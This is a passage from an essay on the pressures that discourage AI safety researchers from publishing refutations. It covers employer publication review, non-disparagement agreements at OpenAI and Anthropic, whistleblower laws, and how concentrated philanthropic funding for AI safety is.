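Two friends who work for the same company can settle a doubt about an experiment in private, but they may not be free to publish the answer. Suppose the critic of the lie-detecting probe works at the same company as the team that built it. The critic can get the test set quickly, and the team may even welcome the criticism. But the company decides whether outsiders ever read the write-up. It also pays the critic's salary, and its contracts may restrict what the critic says after leaving. Researchers elsewhere have weaker ties to the company, though some hope to work there and others need its models for their experiments.

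### Review before publication

DeepMind and OpenAI tightened control over what staff could publish or post online from about 2022, as they began to commercialize their products, according to Transformer. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers being fairly well insulated from commercial concerns but suspects this is harder now. One former employee said OpenAI's reviewers dealt more with appearances than with rigor, and called them an "enormous apparatus." A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be face a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides.

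Uneven review can distort what readers see even if every published paper is correct. Suppose a company's researchers finish 100 papers that flatter the company and 100 that don't, and reviewers clear 95 of the flattering papers and 60 of the others. About 61% of the published papers (95 out of 155) are then flattering. Researchers who expect this will also choose different projects. If each project takes six months, a published paper requires about ten months of work on average when the chance of clearance is 60%, but little more than six when it is 95%. This gives even researchers who fear nobody's reaction a good reason to avoid unflattering projects.

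An employee's refutation of the company's own probe would probably be unflattering to the company. If the company relies on the probe, its engineers have strong reason to fix the flaw, but the company may still keep the failure private, in which case outsiders who copied the method would keep using it. Companies do sometimes announce disappointing news about research, as Google DeepMind did when it pulled back from some of its interpretability work.

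Some restrictions come from confidentiality policies rather than concern about appearances. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, declined to comment on a message he had seen, citing the company's confidentiality policy, which he endorses. He added that nobody should take this as a hint either way. Such a policy works only if employees follow it consistently. If they commented whenever the answer was harmless, their silence would reveal when it wasn't. When they do follow it consistently, outsiders can learn very little from an employee's silence.

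### Contracts that outlast the job

A non-disparagement agreement, in which a current or former employee promises not to criticize the employer, can let a company restrict what people say after they leave. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI's exit documents forbade former employees from ever criticizing the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Piper wrote that these were likely worth millions of dollars (quoted in Willison 2024).

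OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They say that media coverage made the company back down and that the law offered him little protection.

The threat of having shares taken back deters researchers from criticizing a company far more than the chance that criticism will lower the shares' value. If a researcher holds $2 million in shares and publishing a refutation would lower the company's value by 0.001%, publishing would cost the researcher $20. If publishing instead carried a 1% chance of losing all the shares, the expected cost would be $20,000.

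OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He admitted that its exit documents had contained a provision for this, said he hadn't known about it, and apologized in a statement that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. But the provision could still have discouraged former employees from criticizing the company.

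On May 23, OpenAI confirmed that it was releasing most former employees from the agreements and told them it would not cancel vested shares, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). *OpenAI Fallout*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that the release covered only one-directional agreements, in which only the employee makes a promise. The post also expressed doubt that every former employee had received the message, and noted that anyone still bound could not say so.

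*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noted how few people had publicly confirmed their release from non-disparagement agreements. The title refers to "warrant canaries," statements on a company's website that it has never had to hand over customer data, which the company can delete if that changes. Former employees can similarly announce that they are free to criticize OpenAI, which lets outsiders see who hasn't done so and might still be bound by an agreement.

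Anthropic's agreements became public soon afterwards. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, alleged in *Habryka's Shortform Feed* that Anthropic had offered at least one employee significant money to promise never to criticize the company or reveal the promise. He said he knew this from private information and was not aware of any threat to vested equity.

Cofounder Sam McCandlish replied that Anthropic had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the US. He said the company had been removing the terms since June 1, anyone who had signed could say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people raising safety concerns. He also regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. Habryka said this seemed to be "a straightforward lie," because the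 agreements he had seen explicitly required secrecy. A former employee confirmed that his agreement was explicit, but thought McCandlish might not have known about it. Anthropic then said that it did not deny having offered confidential agreements, and that everyone was now free to disclose them.

A startup founder in the same discussion thought the terms were ordinary. An investor and a law firm had each given the founder a severance template containing both clauses. Someone who refused to sign a standard agreement would usually give up only a few weeks' or months' extra pay, which is much less pressure than OpenAI put on its staff. One person who left Anthropic in June 2023 said the company had never offered him such an agreement, so the practice was not universal there.

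In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda published the terms he signed when he left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there. He received a cash payment and had no equity to lose, and Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to help him. In hindsight, he thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered refusing. Anthropic agreed to release him from the terms when he asked in 2024.

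His agreement barred each side from making "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, and on Anthropic's side this included its directors, officers and employees. A true but disparaging remark about a single employee could therefore break it. If somebody at Anthropic had built the lie-detecting probe, a former colleague who wanted to write that it measured only length would have had to consider whether that was disparaging. A lawyer might well say no, because showing that an experiment failed needn't disparage the person who ran it. But the doubt alone could discourage someone who had little to gain from publishing the refutation. The agreement made exceptions for disclosures that British employment law protects and for reports of crimes or regulatory breaches, but these don't cover pointing out an ordinary experimental error.

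Once free to speak, Nanda wrote that he had little disparaging to say, and he didn't say he had withheld a refutation. His main criticism was that Anthropic seemed willing to push AI capabilities forward without clear public positions on doing so. He also said he would seriously consider returning in the right circumstances. That gives him a reason to stay on good terms with the company, although he still criticized it.

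### Whistleblower law in 2026

If both companies have kept to their 2024 changes, researchers who leave them now should not face the same terms. New laws also offer some protection, mainly to people who report dangers. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. Developers of the most powerful models cannot stop covered employees from telling internal or external authorities about a catastrophic danger to public health or safety, or about a violation of SB 53. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that these developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and give whistleblowers monthly updates.

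The law applies only to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, or have begun such a training run. In late January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to meet this threshold, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A state panel had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. After late bargaining with industry, the final version made it hard for people to qualify for protection, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

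Senators from both parties introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025. More than 20 public interest organizations urged Congress to pass it, citing retaliation, nondisclosure agreements and a chilling effect, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) explains that the bill would protect employees who reasonably believe what they report, whether they tell a supervisor with authority to act, a regulator or Congress. It would also prevent employers from using arbitration clauses signed before a dispute to keep disclosures from surfacing. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) that it could leave outside evaluators unprotected when a company contracts them to test its models. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) did not list the bill as enacted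 on August 3, 2026.

These laws would offer little protection for most refutations. An employee who reports that a probe measures only length may be reporting a danger if the company cites the probe as evidence that a powerful model won't deceive people, but is just correcting an error if the probe appears only in a research paper. The laws also mainly protect reports to supervisors and authorities, whereas a refutation has to reach other researchers.

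### How much of the field works at Anthropic

A company that employs much of a field can influence people who have never worked there, whereas non-disparagement agreements bind only people who have signed them. In a 2026 discussion on LessWrong, a participant, apparently Habryka, gave a current guess that around 55% of "talent-weighted" safety people in EA work at Anthropic. He had made spreadsheets over the years and checked the number with other people. His list of full-time safety staff had put Anthropic substantially above 50%, but he thought this overcounted.

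Another participant doubted the estimate, especially if it included non-technical talent. The estimate depends heavily on how much weight each person gets, which is a matter of judgment. If Anthropic employed 30% of the people, it would have 30% of the talent with equal weights, but about 56% if the average person there counted for three times as much as the average person elsewhere. The estimate also covers only people in EA, so it leaves out many academics who could refute a result.

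In a related exchange, METR founder Beth Barnes listed from memory 30 people at Anthropic who had previously worked on safety at other companies, in academia or at nonprofits. She expected to be wrong about roughly two of them, and thought there were probably about 30 more whose cases were less certain. Her list shows that Anthropic has hired many experienced researchers, but it doesn't confirm the 55%, since even 60 people would be only a tenth of the field's estimated 600 technical staff.

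If the estimate is right, and authors and critics come from this group in proportion to their talent, Anthropic would employ both the author and the critic in about 30% of pairs, exactly one of them in about 50%, and neither in about 20%.

The participant who made the estimate argued that employees defer to their employer so strongly that EA and Anthropic are now closely intertwined. The skeptic replied that people in overlapping social circles can still disagree sharply, and that Anthropic's leaders hold very different views from most people in EA who work on AI safety. Deference is more plausible on company strategy than on technical work that interpretability researchers are responsible for themselves, such as checking a probe. A commenter on Nanda's post worried that technical staff who dislike Anthropic's policy work tell themselves that policy is complicated and leave it to the leadership.

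People who hope to join a company may hold back criticism even before they have a contract. One reason is pay. Transformer reports that the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Suppose a job at an AI company would last four years and pay twice what the critic would otherwise earn. If a refutation lowers the critic's chance of getting that job from 20% to 18%, the expected loss is about one month of the critic's ordinary pay (0.02 × 48). If it halves the chance to 10%, the expected loss is nearly five months' pay.

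A good refutation might also raise the critic's chance of being hired, because it shows that they can find mistakes a strong team missed. Nanda advises researchers looking for jobs to tidy their Google Scholar profiles because people, often including him, skim them to judge how impressive a candidate is. A refutation listed there as a paper could help its author, but a forum post might not be listed and a private message wouldn't be.

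### Access to models

Researchers who never want to work at an AI company may still need access to its models, which companies sometimes give safety organizations, occasionally before release. People in AI safety have described their own restraint to Brangus, who cites this access and the chance of working with the companies later as reasons for it. He doesn't name these people, say how many there were or give an example of something they decided not to publish.

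Their statements concern criticism of companies, and people probably hold back less when criticizing research results. A company stands to lose more from an accusation that it broke a safety promise than from news that one team's probe failed. The researchers annoyed by a refutation may also have no say over access, and the staff who do may never have heard of the paper. Brangus himself warns against treating Anthropic as a single person, because it consists of many groups with different incentives.

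Critics can also do much of this work without asking anyone. A researcher can train the same kind of probe on a model anyone can download and see whether it merely measures length. The company could answer that its own model behaves differently, and only someone with access could check. Transformer notes that access varies even within companies, and that some employees report having little more than academics do.

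The distinction between refuting research and criticizing a company doesn't hold for outside evaluators. If a company claims that a safeguard blocks dangerous requests and an evaluator publishes a finding that it doesn't, the finding refutes a research result and also suggests that the company is selling an unsafe product. The evaluator will need access again to test the next model. That need probably discourages refutations most in cases like this, where the result also matters most to the public.

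### One researcher's terms

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He publicly explained the decision and how he would handle the risks to his independence. One objection he listed to so many safety researchers joining Anthropic was that it makes people less willing to speak out against the company. He considered this a real harm and accepted that he was adding to it.

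Before he started at Anthropic, he settled what he could publish. The company has to approve anything specifically about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still planned to keep the communications staff informally updated. He acknowledged that social pressure could still affect what he wrote, and said he would see a strong reason to leave if he couldn't do roughly the public writing he wanted. These terms are generous, but he needs approval to write about the subject where he will know most about any mistakes. A junior researcher without an established readership might not get the same freedom.

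Carlsmith decided to accept equity, at least for now. One commenter objected that someone who evaluates Claude's character should not stand to lose huge sums if the evaluation suggests that further training or release would be unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest and that refusing the shares would largely remove it. But he also valued the money for his security, his family and possible donations, and he noted that someone with only a salary might also fear making trouble. He planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave, and said he might give up the equity later.

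Another Anthropic employee said he had never noticed his equity affecting him when he argued for measures that would cost the company money. He thought that his social surroundings, his secure high-status job and his reluctance to hurt people's feelings influenced him far more. A reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so his not noticing an effect proves little. The employee granted that outsiders had reason to be skeptical. His ranking is plausible for research results, because refuting one would hardly change the share price but could easily hurt the colleague who ran the experiment.

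One argument for letting safety staff hold shares is that it can make them more persuasive inside the company. Colleagues may take a warning more seriously from someone who would also lose money if the company acted on it. Outsiders have more trouble telling what is in the company's interest, so they probably find a critic without shares more convincing.

### Employees who criticize in public

Some employees of AI companies still speak out publicly. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." In 2025, several employees of those companies and of Anthropic signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. As he was joining Anthropic,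 Carlsmith wrote that the technology the company is building has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no one, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

Other disagreements are milder. In the comments on the EA Forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, an Anthropic employee wrote that he "wouldn't personally have said" some remarks by company leaders in a Wired article. He also thought the quotes were misleading in isolation and that some commenters were being uncharitable.

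Accounts differ on what employees can say internally. In the discussion that Habryka started, an Anthropic employee said that he would raise a safety concern in whichever company chat channel seemed appropriate, and was confident that colleagues would welcome it. The company also had an anonymous reporting line for violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. The employee admitted that if a report could have come from only one person, that person would have little protection beyond the company's promise not to retaliate. Brangus has the impression that people at Anthropic frown on colleagues who are openly and extremely critical of the company. Both accounts could be accurate, since people can welcome a specific safety concern and still dislike a colleague who says the whole enterprise is a mistake.

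A refutation of the probe is closer to the specific concern, and a company that welcomes such concerns may well learn of the flaw early. But employees who have criticized their companies in public mostly discussed strategy, leadership and the right to warn about danger. They could address executives or the whole industry, whereas employees who refute the probe have to name colleagues they work beside.

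## Dependence on a few funders

Researchers at nonprofits can publish without a company's permission, but they depend on grants. Suppose the critic of the lie-detecting probe works at a nonprofit, and the grantmaker who recommended the nonprofit's funding also recommended grants to two other groups that build on the probe. If the probe measures only the length of answers, the grantmaker will want to know before spending more on it, but will also be embarrassed. Nobody at the nonprofit can be sure which reaction will matter more when its grant comes up for renewal.

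### How concentrated the money is

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025), Coefficient Giving conceded that it and Good Ventures provided "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety. It asked other donors to correct its blind spots. For example, it had been slow to act on the view that technical safety research was becoming more valuable, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), a smaller fund with several donors, had supported some of that work in the meantime.

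The post did not quantify how concentrated the funding was. The November 1, 2026 edition of *AI safety funder bulletin* makes an estimate possible, though many of its figures are best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | No |
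| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | No |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Yes |
| AISTOF | 15 | 40 | No |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | Four of the five |

By these figures, Coefficient Giving's share was about 72% in 2025 ($409 million of $566 million) and will be about 54% in 2026 ($1,000 million of $1,852 million). Its 2025 figure includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Using the $351 million it reports for technical safety, security and training instead lowers its share to 69%. The table also counts some money twice and leaves out government funding and AI companies' spending on their own safety staff.

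Much of the expected fall in Coefficient Giving's share comes from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation's $250 million is an estimate, and by November it had not published a list of its AI grants or a way to apply for one. Without the foundation, Coefficient Giving's share in 2026 is about 62%. The LessWrong version of *AI safety funder bulletin* said that the other big funders had all been in the field for a long time, so AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors.

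A critic who has annoyed one funder needs other funders to apply to. Six of the thirteen funders take general applications, and together they expect to give about $142 million in 2026, less than 8% of the total. Coefficient Giving runs open calls for particular kinds of work, but it usually finds its grantees through its own research.

Some of the alternatives depend on the same people. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for Good Ventures, also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in its main 2026 round. The rest came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Both men are funding the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which evaluators advise several donors at once. BlueDot Impact, which makes small grants to individuals, received $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and has since taken over Coefficient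 Giving's grants for people changing careers. The head of another small fund is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons.

This overlap matters because extra funders protect a critic only if they decide separately. Suppose a researcher applies to four funders, each with a 20% chance of accepting. The chance of at least one grant is about 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). If one funder is offended and certain to refuse, the chance falls to 49%. If the other three copy its decision, it falls to zero. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, argues for several large funders partly because people in different organizations are more likely to think independently. It contrasts this with a field in which one funder sets a "party line."

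New donors may not reduce the field's dependence on a few funders if they take the same advice. Coefficient Giving advised more than 20 individual AI safety donors in 2025. A researcher whom its staff considered careless could therefore lose funding from those donors as well as from Good Ventures. However, Coefficient Giving also refers donors to advisers and funds that work separately from it.

Small funders can have more influence than their budgets suggest. Many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If a group limits Good Ventures to half of its budget and another donor withdraws $100,000, the group also has to turn down $100,000 from Good Ventures, so offending the smaller donor costs it $200,000.

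### Punishment, fear and agreement

A funder could punish critics by rejecting their grant applications. Researchers could also stay silent because they fear this, even if the funder would never do it. Or the funder could prefer applicants who share its views, which would leave the people most likely to object without a salary to support them while they check results.

Such a preference can have a large effect even when nobody says anything critical. In an invented example, 50 researchers think that probes are a promising way to catch lying models and 50 doubt it. A funder supports 60% of the believers and 20% of the doubters, so 30 believers and 10 doubters get grants. If the funder had made the same number of grants but ignored opinions about probes, it would have funded 20 doubters on average. The preference therefore leaves 10 fewer funded doubters, the same number that would be lost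 if half of the 20 were frightened into silence. Anonymity or a promise not to retaliate wouldn't get those 10 funded. But if probes really are promising, the funder is right to favor believers, and an outsider can't easily tell whether it is judging well or ignoring other views.

There is some evidence of preferences like this. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, a post from late 2024, reported that Open Philanthropy considered most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason, below its funding bar. An agent foundations researcher who thought the experimental side of the field was mistaken would have had to look elsewhere for money. Other funders support such people on a much smaller scale. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that let people correct them, divided $132,000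 among eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

Punishment is harder to establish, because funders rarely explain individual rejections and can have many innocent reasons for them. A Coefficient Giving staff member listed reasons why a group that performs well may still be short of money, in the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post for the organization. The group may be trying to diversify its donors, its extra spending may fall below the funder's bar, it may have received a grant too recently for staff to review it again, or it may be waiting in a queue.

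The same post says that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. With so much money depending on one person, a critic may worry less about the institution's policy on dissent than about whether a particular grantmaker liked the criticized paper. Comparing critics' renewal rates with those of similar grantees who hadn't criticized anyone would help show whether such worries are justified, but only the funders have the necessary records.

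### "Democratising Risk"

The best known account of fear of funders in this community comes from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who published "Democratising Risk" in 2021. They argued that the study of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) lacked a rigorous and safe methodology. Cremer wrote on the EA Forum that it was the most emotionally draining paper they had ever written. She said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish it, whether funders would turn against them and their institutions, and whether the authors they criticized would be upset.

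About twenty people reviewed the paper, roughly half of them chosen because they were likely to be skeptical, and the published text was version 28. Cremer wrote that many reviewers were exemplary, judging the arguments on their merits and disagreeing respectfully. Others accused her and her co-author of bad intentions or poor scholarship. Some told them that the community welcomed criticism and then, she alleged, tried to stop the paper from being published, largely for fear of offending key funders.

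Senior scholars also warned Cremer and Kemp privately that they could lose any chance of money from EA sources such as Open Philanthropy if they criticized central figures in EA. Cremer didn't claim that any funder had made such a threat, and wrote, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." The account is therefore testimony that people feared retaliation, and doesn't establish whether anyone would have retaliated. Cremer and Kemp were themselves the critics, and they didn't name the scholars, so others can't easily check what was said.

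The warnings also show that a critic's colleagues may have something to lose. In the earlier illustration, a critic with a 3% chance of losing two years of work had an expected loss of 0.72 months. If the same funder pays for ten people at an institute and might hold the criticism against all of them, the expected loss is 7.2 months, and nine-tenths of it falls on people who didn't write the paper. Those colleagues have reason to ask for another round of revisions. Some may also sincerely believe the draft needs one, and the critic can't reliably tell whether a request comes from that belief or from worry about funding.

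Many people privately thanked Cremer and Kemp for a paper they would not have dared to write themselves, and some who said they agreed with it asked not to be named. Cremer and Kemp had also considered publishing it anonymously.

William MacAskill, one of the founders of EA, replied under Cremer's post that it pained him to hear what had happened. He said he would be excited to fund or otherwise support in-depth criticism of the ideas of EA and longtermism, or of the practical conclusions people had drawn from them. He invited anyone interested to contact him and said he would try to consider their suggestions by the end of January. This is direct evidence that at least one leading figure wanted to reward critics, contrary to what the senior scholars had predicted. But MacAskill could not promise how Open Philanthropy would treat an applicant, and he offered support specifically for criticism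 of ideas.

"Democratising Risk" criticized a field's assumptions, and part of it argued for more democracy in decisions about risk. Cremer thought reviewers demanded far more evidence for such claims than for views closer to the community's own. Reviewers would have less to dispute in a refutation of the probe, since they could rerun the test with answers of equal length. The refutation would also be less likely to offend a major donor, who may never have heard of the probe. The case is good evidence that some scholars feared funders in 2021, but weak evidence that such fear prevents technical refutations.

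Funders can also pay for technical criticism directly. Schmidt Sciences, one of the smaller funders, is running an interpretability competition between a "red team" and a "blue team" (usually attackers and defenders), though outsiders cannot apply. Finding flaws is part of the job in such a contest, so the other team has less reason to take criticism personally.

### The adviser and the donor

Three years after "Democratising Risk," Open Philanthropy's staff and critics argued publicly about how it treated people who disagreed with it. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its AI governance grants, started the discussion in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024) to correct what he saw as common misconceptions. He wrote that Open Philanthropy turned down the vast majority of the opportunities it saw, so people could not tell from a rejection alone why it had happened. He also said it was happy to work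 with people who were highly critical of it.

Muehlhauser later added a colleague's list of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees who had criticized leading AI companies, because some people seemed to doubt that such criticism was common. A commenter questioned several of the names. Muehlhauser withdrew the names of two journalists at Future Perfect, a section of Vox, because Open Philanthropy had never funded the section. He defended including a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy had funded in the past.

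The corrected list still shows that people could take this money and criticize AI companies in public. Muehlhauser called it a convenience sample, so it can't show how many others held back. It also doesn't show whether grantees could safely criticize Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures, and it provides little evidence about refutations. A grantee who accuses an AI company of recklessness may be saying what a safety funder believes.

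One person who replied to Muehlhauser accepted that Open Philanthropy tolerated its critics but guessed that this was "much less true" of Good Ventures. The writer was apparently Oliver Habryka, who had made similar arguments under his own name. He thought that public criticism of Good Ventures or Moskovitz could strongly affect whether a grant went through, and that criticism of Open Philanthropy would have much less effect. This matters because Open Philanthropy only recommended grants, and the donor decided whether to pay. Muehlhauser answered several other points in the reply but not this one.

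The two also disagreed about how much a critic could rely on other donors. The reply put Good Ventures at 95% or more of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and its author offered to bet that the true figure for 2024 was above 90%. Muehlhauser said the 95% figure was wrong, including for his own team. Other donors have since become more important. In 2025 they supplied more than $200 million of a total of just over $1 billion across all causes, so Good Ventures' share was probably around 80%.

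Habryka knew these funders well, but he was also a disappointed grantee. By his account, Open Philanthropy had stopped funding all of his organization's work except LessWrong. In another discussion from about that time, he wrote that Open Philanthropy's longtermist grantees could not say controversial things or annoy its allies, and that those who didn't take the hint would get less and less money. He warned first that he was speculating about motives, which is hard to do well. He also guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that Redwood Research could no longer get Open Philanthropy funding. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving named Redwood as the recipient of more than $70 million over two years. Policies may have changed in between, but even a well-connected critic's guesses are weak evidence of what a funder will do.

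A commenter who disagreed with Habryka on much else also described pressure to "stay in line" around Open Philanthropy, including a habit of checking with others before saying or doing anything. The examples came mainly from policy work, where funders worried that inexperienced advocates might do harm.

### What the donor said

Moskovitz had discussed some of this earlier in 2024, after Good Ventures decided to stop funding several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. These included research on whether AI systems could have moral standing. When Open Philanthropy announced the change, it called the field's heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk.

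Moskovitz said that energy and attention, as well as money, limited how many areas he could support. He and Cari Tuna had dropped areas that combined "low conviction" with the "highest pain potential." He said his earlier comment about reducing his "attack surface" referred to attacks from people in EA who wanted to debate the limits of what he would pay for. A donor who feels this way may drop a whole area because arguing about it is tiring, even if the donor holds nothing against the people arguing. Researchers in that area would still lose their grants, and they might reasonably conclude that public arguments are dangerous.

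He also objected to the rationalist community's willingness to discuss offensive ideas apart from their social consequences. He thought rationalists who wanted full discretion over the money should look for funders who shared more of their outlook. Habryka complained that the new policy worked like a blacklist, because it could disqualify people for their associations even if their other work was good. Moskovitz said he had first tried to make finer distinctions, but couldn't know everyone well enough to make them reliably. The exchange is good evidence that a major donor avoided people whose norms he disliked, but it doesn't show that he punished anyone for a criticism.

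Moskovitz accepted Habryka's description of how Open Philanthropy staff felt about the changes. "There is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions," he wrote, adding that he hadn't intended this and would try to reduce it. He seems to have meant the effect on Open Philanthropy's own employees, who chose which grants to recommend. If employees hesitate to recommend an unpopular researcher, that researcher may never learn that the donor would have approved the grant.

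Good Ventures reopened some of these areas in October 2025, including work on the moral standing of AI systems. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving said that by default it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. This removes one possible reason for them to dislike a refutation, since neither would lose money if it lowered the value of those companies.

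### Grants lost and kept after public disputes

Habryka's own case is evidence against the idea that funders simply retaliate against critics. He publicly told Moskovitz that the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were "quite bad for the world." Two years later he launched Lightcone Commons with Moskovitz among its first funders. The launch announcement tentatively put Moskovitz's contribution at $5 million for the first round, and $10 million over the first year if all went well. Most of that money goes to other people's projects, but Lightcone Commons takes a 3% fee, or about $150,000 on $5 million. Habryka runs LessWrong, so a junior researcher can't count on the same treatment.

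Other people have criticized the funders they worked for or depended on. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), someone who had just spent weeks recommending grants for SFF called the process slow and badly designed, and predicted that most other recommenders in the same group had also had a bad experience. A reader objected that the post damaged SFF's reputation and suggested a private note might have been better. SFF's staff replied with factual corrections and admitted that their software didn't always meet a high standard. That September, the head of the company that runs SFF acknowledged that the round had caused confusion and delays.

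Another recommender endorsed the criticism but, at SFF's suggestion, had agreed not to publish a separate concern until SFF settled its policy in September. The request may have been sensible, since the policy could still change, but it delayed the complaint that mattered most to the recommender.

Transformer has criticized its own main funder, Coefficient Giving. Its March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported an accusation by Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Elmore alleged that Coefficient Giving did not fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests." A funder may also turn down PauseAI US because it thinks a pause is bad policy or the campaign is ineffective, which would mean it prefers applicants who agree with it.

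The clearest case of a grant lost over something the recipient said is that of the alignment researcher John Wentworth. SFF withdrew its recommendation of a grant to him on October 3, 2026, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. SFF said that after announcing the grant it had learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF." He had already received an earlier, faster grant. SFF did not say that he had criticized a funder or refuted anyone's research, so the case shouldn't count as retaliation for criticism. It does show that a funder may withdraw an announced grant over a researcher's public statements, and cautious researchers may not distinguish those statements from criticism.

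These disputes concerned strategy, values or how a funder was run, and none began with someone showing that an experiment had failed. Funders have more reason to take criticism of these things personally than criticism of an experiment. A funder can usually learn something useful from a refutation of the probe, if the grantmaker who backed it is willing to admit the mistake.

### Donations from Anthropic's staff

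Anthropic's founders and employees may soon become another major source of money. In January, Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* that all seven founders have pledged to give away that share. Other employees have committed shares in the company that could be worth billions of dollars, and Anthropic says it will match them. In March, Transformer estimated that the founders' pledges would be worth about $37.8 billion if Anthropic went public at its $380 billion valuation. The pledges would then be worth nearly four times Moskovitz's estimated wealth.

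Neither Fore nor Transformer reported any payments on these pledges, and in November 2026 the funder bulletin had no separate entry for the founders' giving. The sums depend on the company's share price, and the founders may prefer other causes, such as global health. If they gave the $37.8 billion over twenty years and a quarter of it went to AI safety, the field would receive about $470 million a year, or about a quarter of what the funders in the bulletin expect to give in 2026.

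A nonprofit could depend on donations from the people whose work it checks. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy announced in February 2026 recommends that independent bodies review AI companies' claims about safety, and requires that these bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, noted on LessWrong that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become a major source of donations to potential reviewers. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares could still have to lay off staff if the company's employees stopped giving. Karnofsky himself co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, and Joe Carlsmith later also moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic.

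Nonprofits differ in whether they accept money from AI companies and their employees. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions." This allows gifts from other employees, but METR said that in practice it had generally been much stricter and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published conflict-of-interest policies on gifts from employees of those companies. They may have unpublished policies, but outsiders can't check whether they follow them. The Astralis Foundation, a funder, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

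A nonprofit takes less risk in refuting a donor's work when its money comes from many people. Suppose it has a budget of $5 million and receives 40% of it from 200 Anthropic employees, who give $10,000 each. If it refutes one employee's probe and that person stops giving, it loses 0.2% of its budget. If a single founder gave the whole $2 million, refuting that founder's work could lose the nonprofit 40% of its budget. Calling for a law that would stop Anthropic from training its next model may offend many of the 200 employees at once, so staff donations would probably discourage demands for regulation more than they discourage technical refutations.

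### The argument that donors will capture the field

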